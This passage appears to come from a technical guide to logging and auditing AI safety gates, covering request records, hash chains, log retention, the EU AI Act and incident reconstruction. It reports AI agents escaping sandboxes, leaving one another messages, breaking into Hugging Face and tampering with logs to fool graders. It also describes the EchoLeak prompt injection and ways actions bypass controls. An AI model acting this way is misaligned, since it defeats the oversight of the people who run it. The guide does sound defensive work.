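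The record also needs the permissions that applied at the time. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the log must contain both the agent's identity and the information that determines whether the agent may act.

The order of events can change the meaning of an action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and drafts an email. A policy check blocks the draft, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the query and the sent email, an investigator can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check.

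Timestamps alone may put events in the wrong order, because the clocks of different servers rarely agree exactly. At 50 tokens a second, a clock error of a tenth of a second amounts to five tokens, so the record could show that the service released text after a flag when it had released it just before. The gate can avoid this by numbering its events and recording token positions alongside the times.

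### What each check received

A log can record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. If it records a database call but not the query or the returned data, investigators know that the agent used the database but not what it looked up.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store the inputs and outputs of every component by default, including classifiers and other guardrails. The paper discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the agent's output and the model's written reasoning.

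A gate should also record which part of the text each check received, since some checks get only the last message or one chunk of an answer. Start and end positions let an investigator tell whether a check misclassified a harmful passage or never received it.

Each log entry can hold a hash of the text, a short fingerprint computed from it, instead of a full copy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this, with the text kept in a separate store, and assumes 512 bytes per event as an illustration. At that size, an agent run with a thousand events needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day need half a terabyte, plus the stored text. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a stored text is the original, but can't recover a deleted text from it.

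Logging software can also omit content without warning. For example, an older logging format in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit skips messages whose role it doesn't recognise, such as "function". Recording the number of messages the model received would at least show that some are missing from the log.

### Scores and settings

The novelist's merged score of 0.875 passes at a threshold of 1.0 and fails at 0.8. The record must therefore include the threshold used at the time, since the current configuration file may have a different one. A single version number can identify all the settings if the operator keeps every old version.

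The protected model's version matters even if the gate hasn't changed, because Shire and Kim found that a model update can multiply a probe's false positives. An investigator can see from version numbers that something changed, but not what. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a change log for each version, covering training data, methods and the surrounding software. They give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model overly flattering. Even with full access to its own records, OpenAI offered only a tentative explanation, that several changes that had looked beneficial individually might have caused the problem together.

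Raw scores distinguish a near miss from a clear pass. They also let an operator work out which past requests a different threshold would have flagged. The auditors of CASCADE could not do this, because it never logged its main score.

A probe produces a score for every token, and storing them all is practical. At four bytes each, the scores for the novelist's 420 tokens take up 1,680 bytes. Ten million answers of that length would need about 17 gigabytes a day before compression. If the gate stores only the running average, the operator can still test a different threshold but would have to work backwards to the original scores to test a different amount of smoothing. If it stores only the highest average, the operator can't test different smoothing at all.

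### Checks that never ran

If a log has no entry for a check, the check may not have run, or it may have run without leaving a record. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem for agents and suggest that each phase may need explicit entries at its start and end.

The problem is easier for a gate, because the operator knows in advance which checks each kind of request should go through. The gate can list the expected checks when a request arrives and later give each one a status, such as "completed", "timed out", "failed", "skipped", "disabled" or "not applicable". If a check still has no status at the end, the software crashed or the log is incomplete.

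The record must also include the reason a check was skipped. For example, the first design from Netresearch doesn't screen streamed answers. A status of "skipped: streaming" would prevent anyone from mistaking these for answers that had passed. A status of "disabled" would have made it easy to count the contractor exchanges that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers never examined.

### A record for the novelist's request

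Suppose the gate fails closed, the service holds back the latest 25 tokens, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. The following record uses the numbers from the earlier example, with invented IDs, times and version numbers.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request | r-81, fourth message in session s-20 |
| User | u-55, through the web app, standard permissions |
| Text | Prompt p-81 and answer a-81 in the protected store, each with a hash |
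| Model | Requested: chat-7.2. Answered: chat-7.2. Fallback: none |
| Checks | Prompt check 3.1, probe 7.2b, exchange classifier 2.0, final check 1.7 |
| Configuration | Policy 12, merge rule 5: weights 0.55 and 0.45, escalation at 0, blocking at 1.0, fail closed |
| Human override | None |

The second part lists the events in order.

| No. | Seconds | Token | Event |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | – | Request arrives |
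| 2 | 0.06 | – | Prompt check completed: "controversial", continue |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | Model starts |
| 4 | 6.30 | 310 | Probe logit 2.0: escalate |
| 5 | 6.34 | 312 | Exchange classifier logit −0.5 for text up to token 310; merged score 0.875: continue |
| 6 | 8.50 | 420 | Model stops normally; final check starts |
| 7 | 10.50 | 420 | Final check timed out, no score |
| 8 | 10.50 | 420 | Missing-result rule decides; intended action: withhold the answer |
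| 9 | 10.51 | 395 | Actual action: 25 tokens withheld; last token released: 395 |

The time-out cut the answer off, and no check had judged the text harmful enough to block. No retry or backup check ran between events 7 and 8, although the request was doubtful enough to justify one.

The investigator can also use the token positions to work out what would have happened under another setting. With a blocking threshold of 0.8, the gate would have stopped the answer based on the score for token 310. If the classifier had returned its result instantly, the novelist would have received 285 tokens.

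### Why "blocked: false" is not enough

If the same gate had failed open, its log might have contained a single field, "blocked: false". That would have been accurate, but the same value fits requests with very different histories:

- Every check ran and passed the answer.
- The final check timed out, and the gate let the answer through.
- An operator had switched the final check off.
- The model itself refused, so the gate had nothing to block.
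- The gate sent the request to a fallback model.
- A reviewer overturned a block.

In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, a gate that failed open would log about 10,000 answers a day that the final check never evaluated, and nobody could tell them apart from the rest.

"Blocked: true" can be just as misleading. It would be a fair summary of event 8 in the novelist's record, but it would omit that the system had already sent 395 of the 420 tokens.

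The record needs separate fields for the intended and the actual action. The sample tool-call entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists the decision, such as "allow", separately from the outcome. It also links the call to the session, the agent's plan and the permission used. An investigator can then search for every call that used a particular permission after the plan changed.

Different components should record the gate's verdict and the action actually taken. If the gate records both, it may copy its verdict into the action field, and the two fields will agree even when the block fails. The software that sends the text or runs the tool should record the action. Such an entry would have exposed the programming error that let text through after a flag in Anthropic's first red-teaming exercise. The last token released is still only an upper limit on what the user read, because the connection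 may have dropped or the user may have closed the page.

The effect of a tool call can also differ from what the gate decided. The gate may allow a payment that the bank then rejects, or cancel a call that has already started. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording details of the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, before, during and after the call, along with any errors.

Recording tool calls in this much detail need not slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and records the tool's name, arguments and output, the time, and the program's decision. Across 1,000 calls, checking and recording together added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. However, Aegis identifies only the immediate caller and the session, so an investigator may still have to trace who gave the original instruction.

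If a gate switches models partway through a streamed answer, the record must also contain the token at which the fallback model took over. Otherwise an investigator may blame the fallback model for text that the first model generated.

The software should log each human override as a new entry with the reviewer's ID, the time, the reason and the text the reviewer saw. If it overwrites the original verdict instead, the log loses every false positive that reviewers correct, and the gate looks more accurate than it is.

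### OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent

Operators can take some of these fields from existing projects. OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for monitoring software. It describes each operation as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time and usually a link to a parent operation. Open Policy Agent is a program that uses written rules to make decisions for other software, such as whether Bob may open a page with his salary, and it can log each decision.

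The table compares the attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* with the fields in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*.

| What the record needs | OpenTelemetry | Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Links to related events | Conversation and response IDs, parent span | Decision and trace IDs |
| Model | Requested and answering model | Only if the gate supplies it |
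| Text | Optional | The input to the decision, with a list of removed fields |
| Scores | General evaluation score, no threshold | Only if the gate supplies them |
| Policy version | None | Version of the policy files |
| Verdict and deciding rule | None | Result, and rule IDs if the policy's authors assigned them |
| Time-out of a check | Only as an error on a separate span | Only if the gate supplies it |
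| Last token released | None | None |

OpenTelemetry's fields describe the call to the model well, but they would make the novelist's request look like an ordinary success. They would show a finish reason of "stop" and an output of 420 tokens. Both values are correct for the model, but the user received only 395 tokens.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them in June to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August. Operators should check that repository for new fields before defining their own.

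Microsoft has extended the format for its own software by adding a span for each guardrail, attached to the model or tool call that it protects. Each span records the decision, the reason and any error, and can contain several findings. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* lists fields for the policy's ID and version, the type and severity of the risk, and a score between 0 and 1. A finding can also include notes without personal data, such as "pattern:ssn" for a detected social security number. These additions cover much of what the general conventions leave out, but the finding has no field for the threshold or the last token released.

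Open Policy Agent's log explains a verdict better. It also lists the fields the operator erased or masked, so an investigator can tell a removed password from one that was never there. But the log records only the result that Open Policy Agent returned, not what the calling program then did, and the entry's "requested by" field identifies that program, not the person using it.

Open Policy Agent's options for saving space are risky in a safety gate. One example in its documentation discards every decision in which a rule allowed the request. A gate that did this would lose the records of all its false negatives. Open Policy Agent can also discard entries above a set number per second, which would leave gaps at the busiest times.

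The operator can combine the two formats by using OpenTelemetry for timing and links between events, and storing Open Policy Agent's decision ID in the corresponding span. The operator still has to add the raw scores, the status of each check and what was actually delivered.

### Which actions does the gate check at all?

Even a perfect request record covers only what reaches the gate. If an agent's software opens a network connection directly, a gate in front of the agent's tools neither checks nor records the connection, so the log looks clean.

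*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures this kind of gap. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for placing controls, including one with no controls. Three designs place a gateway between the agent and its tools. Three put checks inside the agent's own software, and one of these also uses a gateway. The last design works in the operating system's kernel, the core program that handles files, processes and network connections.

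Guardscope first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then runs a fixed set of 15 actions on a working system. The actions come from a script, so every run is the same and no language model takes part. Meanwhile, a separate sensor in the kernel records what actually happens. Guardscope compares the sensor's record with the control's log and classifies each action:

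- **Checked:** the control evaluated the action and allowed or denied it.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without any evaluation.
- **Prevented:** something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stopped it.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Because the control's log is a claim that needs checking, guardscope accepts a logged denial only if the sensor found no trace of the action. A control that has started may not be enforcing anything yet, so before each measurement guardscope sends an action that the policy must deny. The run goes ahead only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal.

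| Control | Result for the 15 actions |
|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the web protocol HTTP | Checked only the HTTP tool calls |
| The same gateway with a network filter | Also prevented two direct network actions |
| The agent's own permission checks and a gateway | Checked all 7 tool calls; the other 8 actions bypassed both |
| ActPlane, a control in the kernel | Checked 7 actions and denied one of them; 8 bypassed it |

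ActPlane missed all seven tool calls and one network action. It caught the other seven actions, which the agent's permission checks and the gateway had missed. The two arrangements together would therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together. Adding more controls outside the kernel would help less because, by the team's analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every design that doesn't work in the kernel.

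Kernel records alone can identify a file or a network address, but not the tool call or session behind it, and they include processes unrelated to the agent. Guardscope therefore sends an ID with each tool call and requires the control to copy it into its log. If the control invents an ID, its log entry will not match the call. When an action bypasses the control, guardscope has to match the kernel record by its target, such as a particular file.

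The tests covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. Toyoda and colleagues also stress that "checked" doesn't mean the control made the right decision. A control that allowed every harmful action could still get the maximum score for coverage.

An operator can find gaps in a chatbot gate's log by comparing it with an independent count of answers. If the model server completed 10,000,000 answers in a day and the gate recorded verdicts for 9,990,000, the other 10,000 answers either bypassed the gate or had their records lost.

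### Proof for someone outside the company

The operator can run guardscope, but a customer who uses another company's agent can't install a sensor on that company's servers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to give that customer evidence that a check ran.

The agent runs inside a wrapper program that contains a publicly known guardrail. Both run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can identify the code loaded into it and sign a statement about that code. For each user input *x* and response *r*, the wrapper obtains a signed document that identifies the wrapper and contains

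*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).

The customer calculates the same hash from the input and response, and compares the wrapper's identity with that of the published version. If both match and the signature is valid, the response came from a system running that guardrail. The company can keep the agent's own code and instructions private.

A request record could store this document next to the status of each check, so that an investigator wouldn't have to trust a status of "completed" without evidence. But the document doesn't show that the guardrail's verdict was right. It also covers tool calls only if they pass through the wrapper, so an agent that can act without going through the wrapper still needs a coverage test.

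## Keeping the record intact, private and available

An investigator may open a request record months after the gate wrote it. By then, someone may have changed an entry to hide a mistake, or the operator may have deleted the prompt to protect the user's privacy. Hashes can reveal the changed entry. Deleting the prompt is a policy choice, and Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their policies in 2026.

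### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a text from its hash except by guessing the text and checking whether its hash matches.

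A hash next to each log entry does little to stop someone who can edit the log, because they can replace the entry and the hash together. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

*H*ᵢ = Hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *R*ᵢ),

where *R*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*. Suppose an employee changes event 7 in the novelist's record from "timed out" to "completed, passed". The table shows the correct hash for each event before and after the change, using invented hashes of four characters.

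| Event | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Model stops normally | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 7. Final check timed out | b07c | 91de |
| 8. Missing-result rule decides | 5e22 | c4a8 |
| 9. 25 tokens withheld | d913 | 07bf |

If the employee changes only the text of event 7, it no longer matches its stored hash, b07c. If they also replace that hash with 91de, event 8 no longer matches its own stored hash, which depends on event 7's hash.

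An employee who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from event 7 onwards. This takes an ordinary computer a few seconds for a million short entries, and the new chain passes every internal check. The employee could also delete the last few entries, since the shorter chain would still be consistent.

The operator can prevent both by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as a customer or a timestamping service. OpenIntent, a software project for AI agents, calls this anchoring. An auditor who already holds d913 can tell that a rebuilt chain ending in 07bf has been changed. Entries written since the last handover are unprotected. If a service handles 10 million requests a day, records nine events per request and hands over a hash every hour, an insider could still rewrite up to 3.75 million events without leaving a trace.

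### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

To prove that an old entry belongs to a hash chain, the operator has to supply enough data to recalculate every later hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄,

root = Hash(Hash(*h*₁, *h*₂), Hash(*h*₃, *h*₄)).

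An auditor who has the root can check entry 3 by first calculating *h*₃ from the entry. The operator supplies *h*₄ and Hash(*h*₁, *h*₂), and the auditor hashes them with *h*₃ and compares the result with the root. The auditor never sees the other three entries, which matters when they belong to other users.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs a proof of 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. The example service writes 90 million events a day, so the proof for a day's log needs at most 27 hashes.

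A second kind of proof, a consistency proof, shows that a later tree still contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, works this way. *SCITT Architecture* (2022), from the internet standards body IETF, extended the approach to signed statements about any product or component. The IETF published the final architecture in June 2026.

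The operator of such a log could still show a customer one root and a regulator another. The customer and regulator can detect this only by comparing the roots they received.

### False entries and missing entries

Neither method proves that an entry was true when the gate wrote it. If the final check times out and faulty software logs "completed, passed", the chain will preserve the false entry unchanged. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* treats checking the contents of each entry as a separate task, and arguably the most important one.

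Hashes also can't show that the gate logged every event. According to IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a working draft about automated access to data, showing this requires a second record of events from a party other than the gateway. For a chatbot, the model server's count of completed answers can serve as that record.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), another working draft, proposes a rule that makes some gaps in the record visible. The system logs each request as an attempt before any safety check begins, and later logs exactly one outcome: a refusal, a generated answer or an error. Once all requests have finished, the number of attempts must equal the number of outcomes. An attempt without an outcome means the request is still in progress or its record is incomplete.

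Kamimura acknowledges that the rule can't reveal a request that bypassed logging altogether. The three outcomes are also too coarse for a streaming gate. The novelist's request timed out after 395 tokens had been sent, so it was partly an error and partly a delivered answer. The format allows extra fields, and an operator of a streaming service would need one to record the last token released.

### Keeping prompts or deleting them

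Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the main argument for keeping prompts and answers. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. For example, a thief using stolen login details may send requests that individually look like the real customer's.

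Stored prompts can contain medical histories, legal advice or unpublished company results. For as long as they are kept, they can be stolen, mishandled by staff or obtained by court order. A bank that lets an AI company store its data may also have to notify its customers and change their contracts.

It is harder to decide how long to keep prompts. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for its most capable models in June 2026, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company hasn't explained why detection needs 30 days in particular. Figures on how far back investigators had to look in past cases would help, since a case that was obvious after two days doesn't justify keeping everyone's prompts for a month.

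An operator doesn't have to choose between keeping everything and keeping nothing.

| What the operator keeps | What it permits later | What it doesn't permit |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Reading the exchange, running new checks on it and comparing it with others | No limit on use, but anyone who gains access can read it |
| Encrypted text | The same, for whoever holds the key | Any use after the key is gone |
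| Hash of the text | Confirming that a copy from elsewhere is the original | Reading the text or running a new check |
| Scores and verdicts | Counting flags and testing another threshold | Judging whether a flag was correct |

For the novelist's complaint, the scores and event log would be enough to explain why the answer broke off, but not to tell whether the sample call was harmful. The hash would be of little use because it covers all 420 tokens and the novelist has only 395, so her copy wouldn't match. The gate would need a separate hash of the delivered text.

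Hashing a short or predictable prompt gives limited privacy, because someone with access to the log can hash likely prompts and look for a match. For example, a six-digit customer number has only a million possible values. Kamimura forbids storing the original prompt and suggests limiting access to the log, the rate of queries and the retention period. Mixing a secret key into each hash would protect prompts better, because nobody could test a guess without the key.

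Keeping only the scores is an established practice. In mid-2026, Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers for customers whose prompts and answers it had agreed not to store. This lets the company notice an account with repeated flags, but if the classifier wrongly flags chemistry homework, for example, the company can't tell from the scores that the flags are mistakes.

A sensible default for most services is to encrypt the text, delete it after a few weeks, and keep the scores, settings and event log for longer. The operator can separately preserve the text of a disputed or seriously harmful request if it records who decided to do so.

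### Who can open the record

Encryption protects the text only from people who can't get the key. If the operator stores the key on the same server as the text, a thief who breaks in gets both. Customers of the large cloud companies can manage their own keys, and can withdraw a key to make the text unreadable.

Anthropic makes an exception to this. According to its *Access Transparency*, it occasionally preserves content for an investigation, for example when a reviewer has confirmed that the content is severely harmful. It then re-encrypts that content outside the customer's key, so the customer can no longer make it unreadable by withdrawing the key. This is reasonable for evidence of a crime, and the preservation appears in the customer's activity log.

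The same log records when an Anthropic employee views the customer's prompts or answers. Each entry gives the message ID, the time, a reason from a fixed list and the employee's department, but not their name. Entries can take up to two business days to appear, so the log can't be used to detect access as it happens. *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes a similar log that Google Cloud keeps of its staff's access.

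Anthropic also adds these events to a signed, append-only log, currently in beta, whose proofs customers can verify on their own computers. This protects customers against later changes to the events, but they still have to trust Anthropic to record every view. Anthropic builds the recording into the internal tools that can reach the content. Automated checks on the content create no entry unless they cause the company to preserve something.

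An attacker who can't read an encrypted log may still delete it. Trend Micro's *Best practice rules for Amazon Bedrock* recommends storage settings that prevent this, such as Amazon's Object Lock, which blocks deletion for a set period, or requiring an extra login step to delete a file.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November. More than 100 customers advised on the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Many of these customers had understood the case for the 30-day rule but couldn't accept it, because their own rules restrict who may read certain documents.

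EFS separates storage from detection. The customer holds the data, and Anthropic's software looks for misuse:

1. The service processes a request and transfers a record of it to the customer's own cloud storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
2. The customer encrypts the records with its own key and keeps them for 30 days.
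3. Automated software scans the records for patterns across requests. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that this happens in occasional 15-minute scans.
4. If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a Safety Case, a report with no prompts or responses in it. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the report includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts.
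5. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and some metadata too, but its staff can't read the content.

The main weakness is in the last step. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, but in a sealed format that the customer's own team can't read directly. The team therefore probably needs a readable copy from its own software, matched by transcript ID. Without one, a company could receive a serious warning and have nothing to investigate. Before turning on EFS, an operator should create a harmless test case and check that its team can find and read the conversation behind the alert.

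EFS also requires the customer to staff the alert queue. This suits a large bank, whose reviewers already have clearance to read the documents involved, but a small company may have nobody available at the weekend. This arrangement works least well when the person misusing the model is on the customer's security team or can influence it, because Anthropic would know that a case existed but couldn't read the evidence.

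Exame notes that EFS does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions in Anthropic's hosted agent service. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and hosted agent sessions under EFS, but its *API and data retention* warns customers not to rely on other features that EFS doesn't cover being blocked.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for a company with a capable security team. Without EFS or an equivalent, it would realistically have to let the AI company hold its prompts, use a less capable model, or give up detection across requests.

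Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. According to OpenAI, the data can stay in storage the customer controls, or OpenAI can store it under keys that only the customer holds.

### How long Anthropic and OpenAI keep the text

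The table compares the two companies' terms for businesses that use their models through an API, as of late November and early December 2026. "Zero data retention" is the industry's term for an agreement not to store prompts and answers.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts and answers go |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, most models | Anthropic doesn't keep them by default |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and their later versions | Anthropic or the cloud provider keeps them for at least 30 days |
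| Anthropic, EFS | The customer keeps them for 30 days |
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI keeps them in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | OpenAI leaves them out of those logs |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer keeps them in its own storage |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI keeps them encrypted, and staff read them only if the law requires it |
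| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep and read what its classifiers flag |

OpenAI's 30-day period is normally a maximum, while Anthropic's is a minimum. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also describes a temporary exception that lets eligible companies use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications until they move to EFS.

Both companies make exceptions to zero retention. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. Its terms apply this "regardless of arrangement", so a customer should ask how the clause works under EFS, where Anthropic is supposed to have no copy. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, and reserves the right to move a customer to one of its last two arrangements for particular models. It can move a customer to Safety Retention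 only if it considers the move necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm.

Besides the abuse-monitoring logs, OpenAI's main interface for generating answers stores each response for at least 30 days by default so that an application can retrieve it later. An operator who checks only the abuse-monitoring terms could easily miss this. Zero data retention turns that storage off.

### What the EU AI Act requires

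The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for high-risk systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or grade exams, and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Adding a safety gate to a general chatbot doesn't make it high-risk. If a company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, the rules will usually apply to that tool.

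| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

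Article 12 requires logs to record events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. It doesn't mention thresholds, merge rules or the last token released, so a log could comply without showing why a gate stopped an answer. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

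The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The AI companies keep prompts for 30 days, much less than the Act's six-month minimum. Once the rules apply, the company with the recruitment tool will need its own log instead of relying on its model supplier's copy. Kamimura's draft recommends that regulated services keep logs for at least two years, four times the Act's minimum.

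A technical standard could eventually settle which events belong in the log. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, was still a draft in 2025, with national standards bodies commenting and voting on it. Operators should check ISO's catalogue for the current version before designing a log around it. A published standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only after the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

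### Limits from data-protection law

By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than it needs, keep it no longer than necessary and use it only for purposes compatible with the original one. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the operator has to justify the one it chooses. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply where data-protection law requires something different.

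The AI Act requires a record of events, but not necessarily the full text of every prompt, so it conflicts with the GDPR less than it appears to. An operator can keep the times, versions, scores and verdicts for six months and delete most of the text after 30 days. A log without text usually still falls under the GDPR, because an account number or session ID can identify a person. Hashed and encrypted data generally do too if the operator can link them back to someone.

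People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and can refuse in some cases, such as when the law requires it to keep the data or when it needs the data for a legal claim. Under EFS, a customer may find it hard to locate one person's prompts in sealed records. If the customer deletes each record after 30 days, most of the data will be gone by about the deadline.

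If a hash chain includes the prompt itself, erasing the prompt also breaks the chain, because an auditor can no longer recalculate that entry's hash. The operator can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only a keyed hash of it in the chain, with a different key for each record. To erase a prompt, the operator deletes the text and that record's key. An auditor can still verify the chain, and nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about what the user wrote.

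## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Deletion schedules keep running after an incident, so the investigator has to save the records first. The investigator then establishes the timeline, finds related requests, works out where the gate failed, replays the traffic and corrects the gate.

In an invented case, a hotel chain's chatbot tells a stranger a guest's room number on 1 May, and the guest complains on 21 May. The hotel deletes prompts and answers after 30 days, so the investigator has ten days to save the conversation.

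### Saving the evidence

The investigator should copy the request records, the text, and what is needed to run the gate again, including the classifiers, the thresholds, the merge rule and, if possible, the protected model. A hash of the copy, held by someone outside the team, can later show that nobody has changed it. The hotel should suspend deletion only for the sessions under investigation, since keeping every guest's messages would be hard to justify under privacy law.

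Stopping the harm can destroy evidence. OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2026 while testing its agents' hacking skills in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have had no internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

A week before the break-in, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied software packages. It took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, according to OpenAI's technical report. Rebuilding the server cleared the messages the agents had been leaving each other there, and investigators could have lost them without the preserved storage. OpenAI later moved the saved versions of the model responsible into restricted storage, which prevents casual use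 but keeps them available for tests.

Agents may also try to alter the evidence. OpenAI found that some had tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool the software that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. Operators should likewise store logs where agents can't write to them.

### Establishing the timeline

A useful timeline shows separately when each event happened, when someone noticed it, and when someone acted on it. The table does this for the Hugging Face incident, using times from OpenAI's two accounts.

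| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses confidential data |
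| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert starts the main investigation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders traced an alert to this type of evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, and a more accurate classifier would not have changed that decision. The alert that started the investigation came later, about eight days after the first disclosure. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

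A review can miss such events if the period it covers starts too late. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July. A review of only that week would miss the June alert.

The hotel's timeline covers a few seconds. The chatbot wrote a 110-token answer, with the room number at token 40. A personal-data classifier, which runs every 30 tokens, returned a high score at token 60, but the answer continued to the end.

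### Finding related requests

The investigator first searches for other requests from the same session and account. In an earlier message, the stranger claimed to be the guest's husband. The account had also asked about three other guests, so the hotel has more people to warn.

Next, the investigator searches for other requests that share the same cause. If a setting let the room number through, every request handled under that setting may have the same problem, even if the users are unconnected.

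Session IDs would have been of limited use in OpenAI's case, because about 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident separately, and stolen credentials provided the link. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server.

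An operator can log a keyed hash of each credential that an agent uses. Investigators can later search for every use of a stolen credential without the log exposing it to another thief.

### Five ways the gate can fail

Harmful text can reach a user because a check did not run, the check scored the text too low, the merge rule outweighed the check's score, the service did not apply the verdict, or the text had already gone out. The table gives the evidence and remedy for each cause, with the hotel's answer as the example.

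| Failure | Evidence in the record | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The check did not run | No score; status "timed out", "disabled" or missing | Restore the check, add a backup and send regular test requests |
| The check scored too low | The check read the room number but returned a low score | Retrain it, lower its threshold or give it more of the conversation |
| The merge rule outweighed it | A high score from one check but a merged score below the threshold | Change the weights or add an override |
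| The action was not applied | Verdict "block", but the service kept sending text | Repair the software that delivers answers |
| The text had already been released | The service stopped at the verdict, but the room number had gone out before | Hold back more text or check it sooner |

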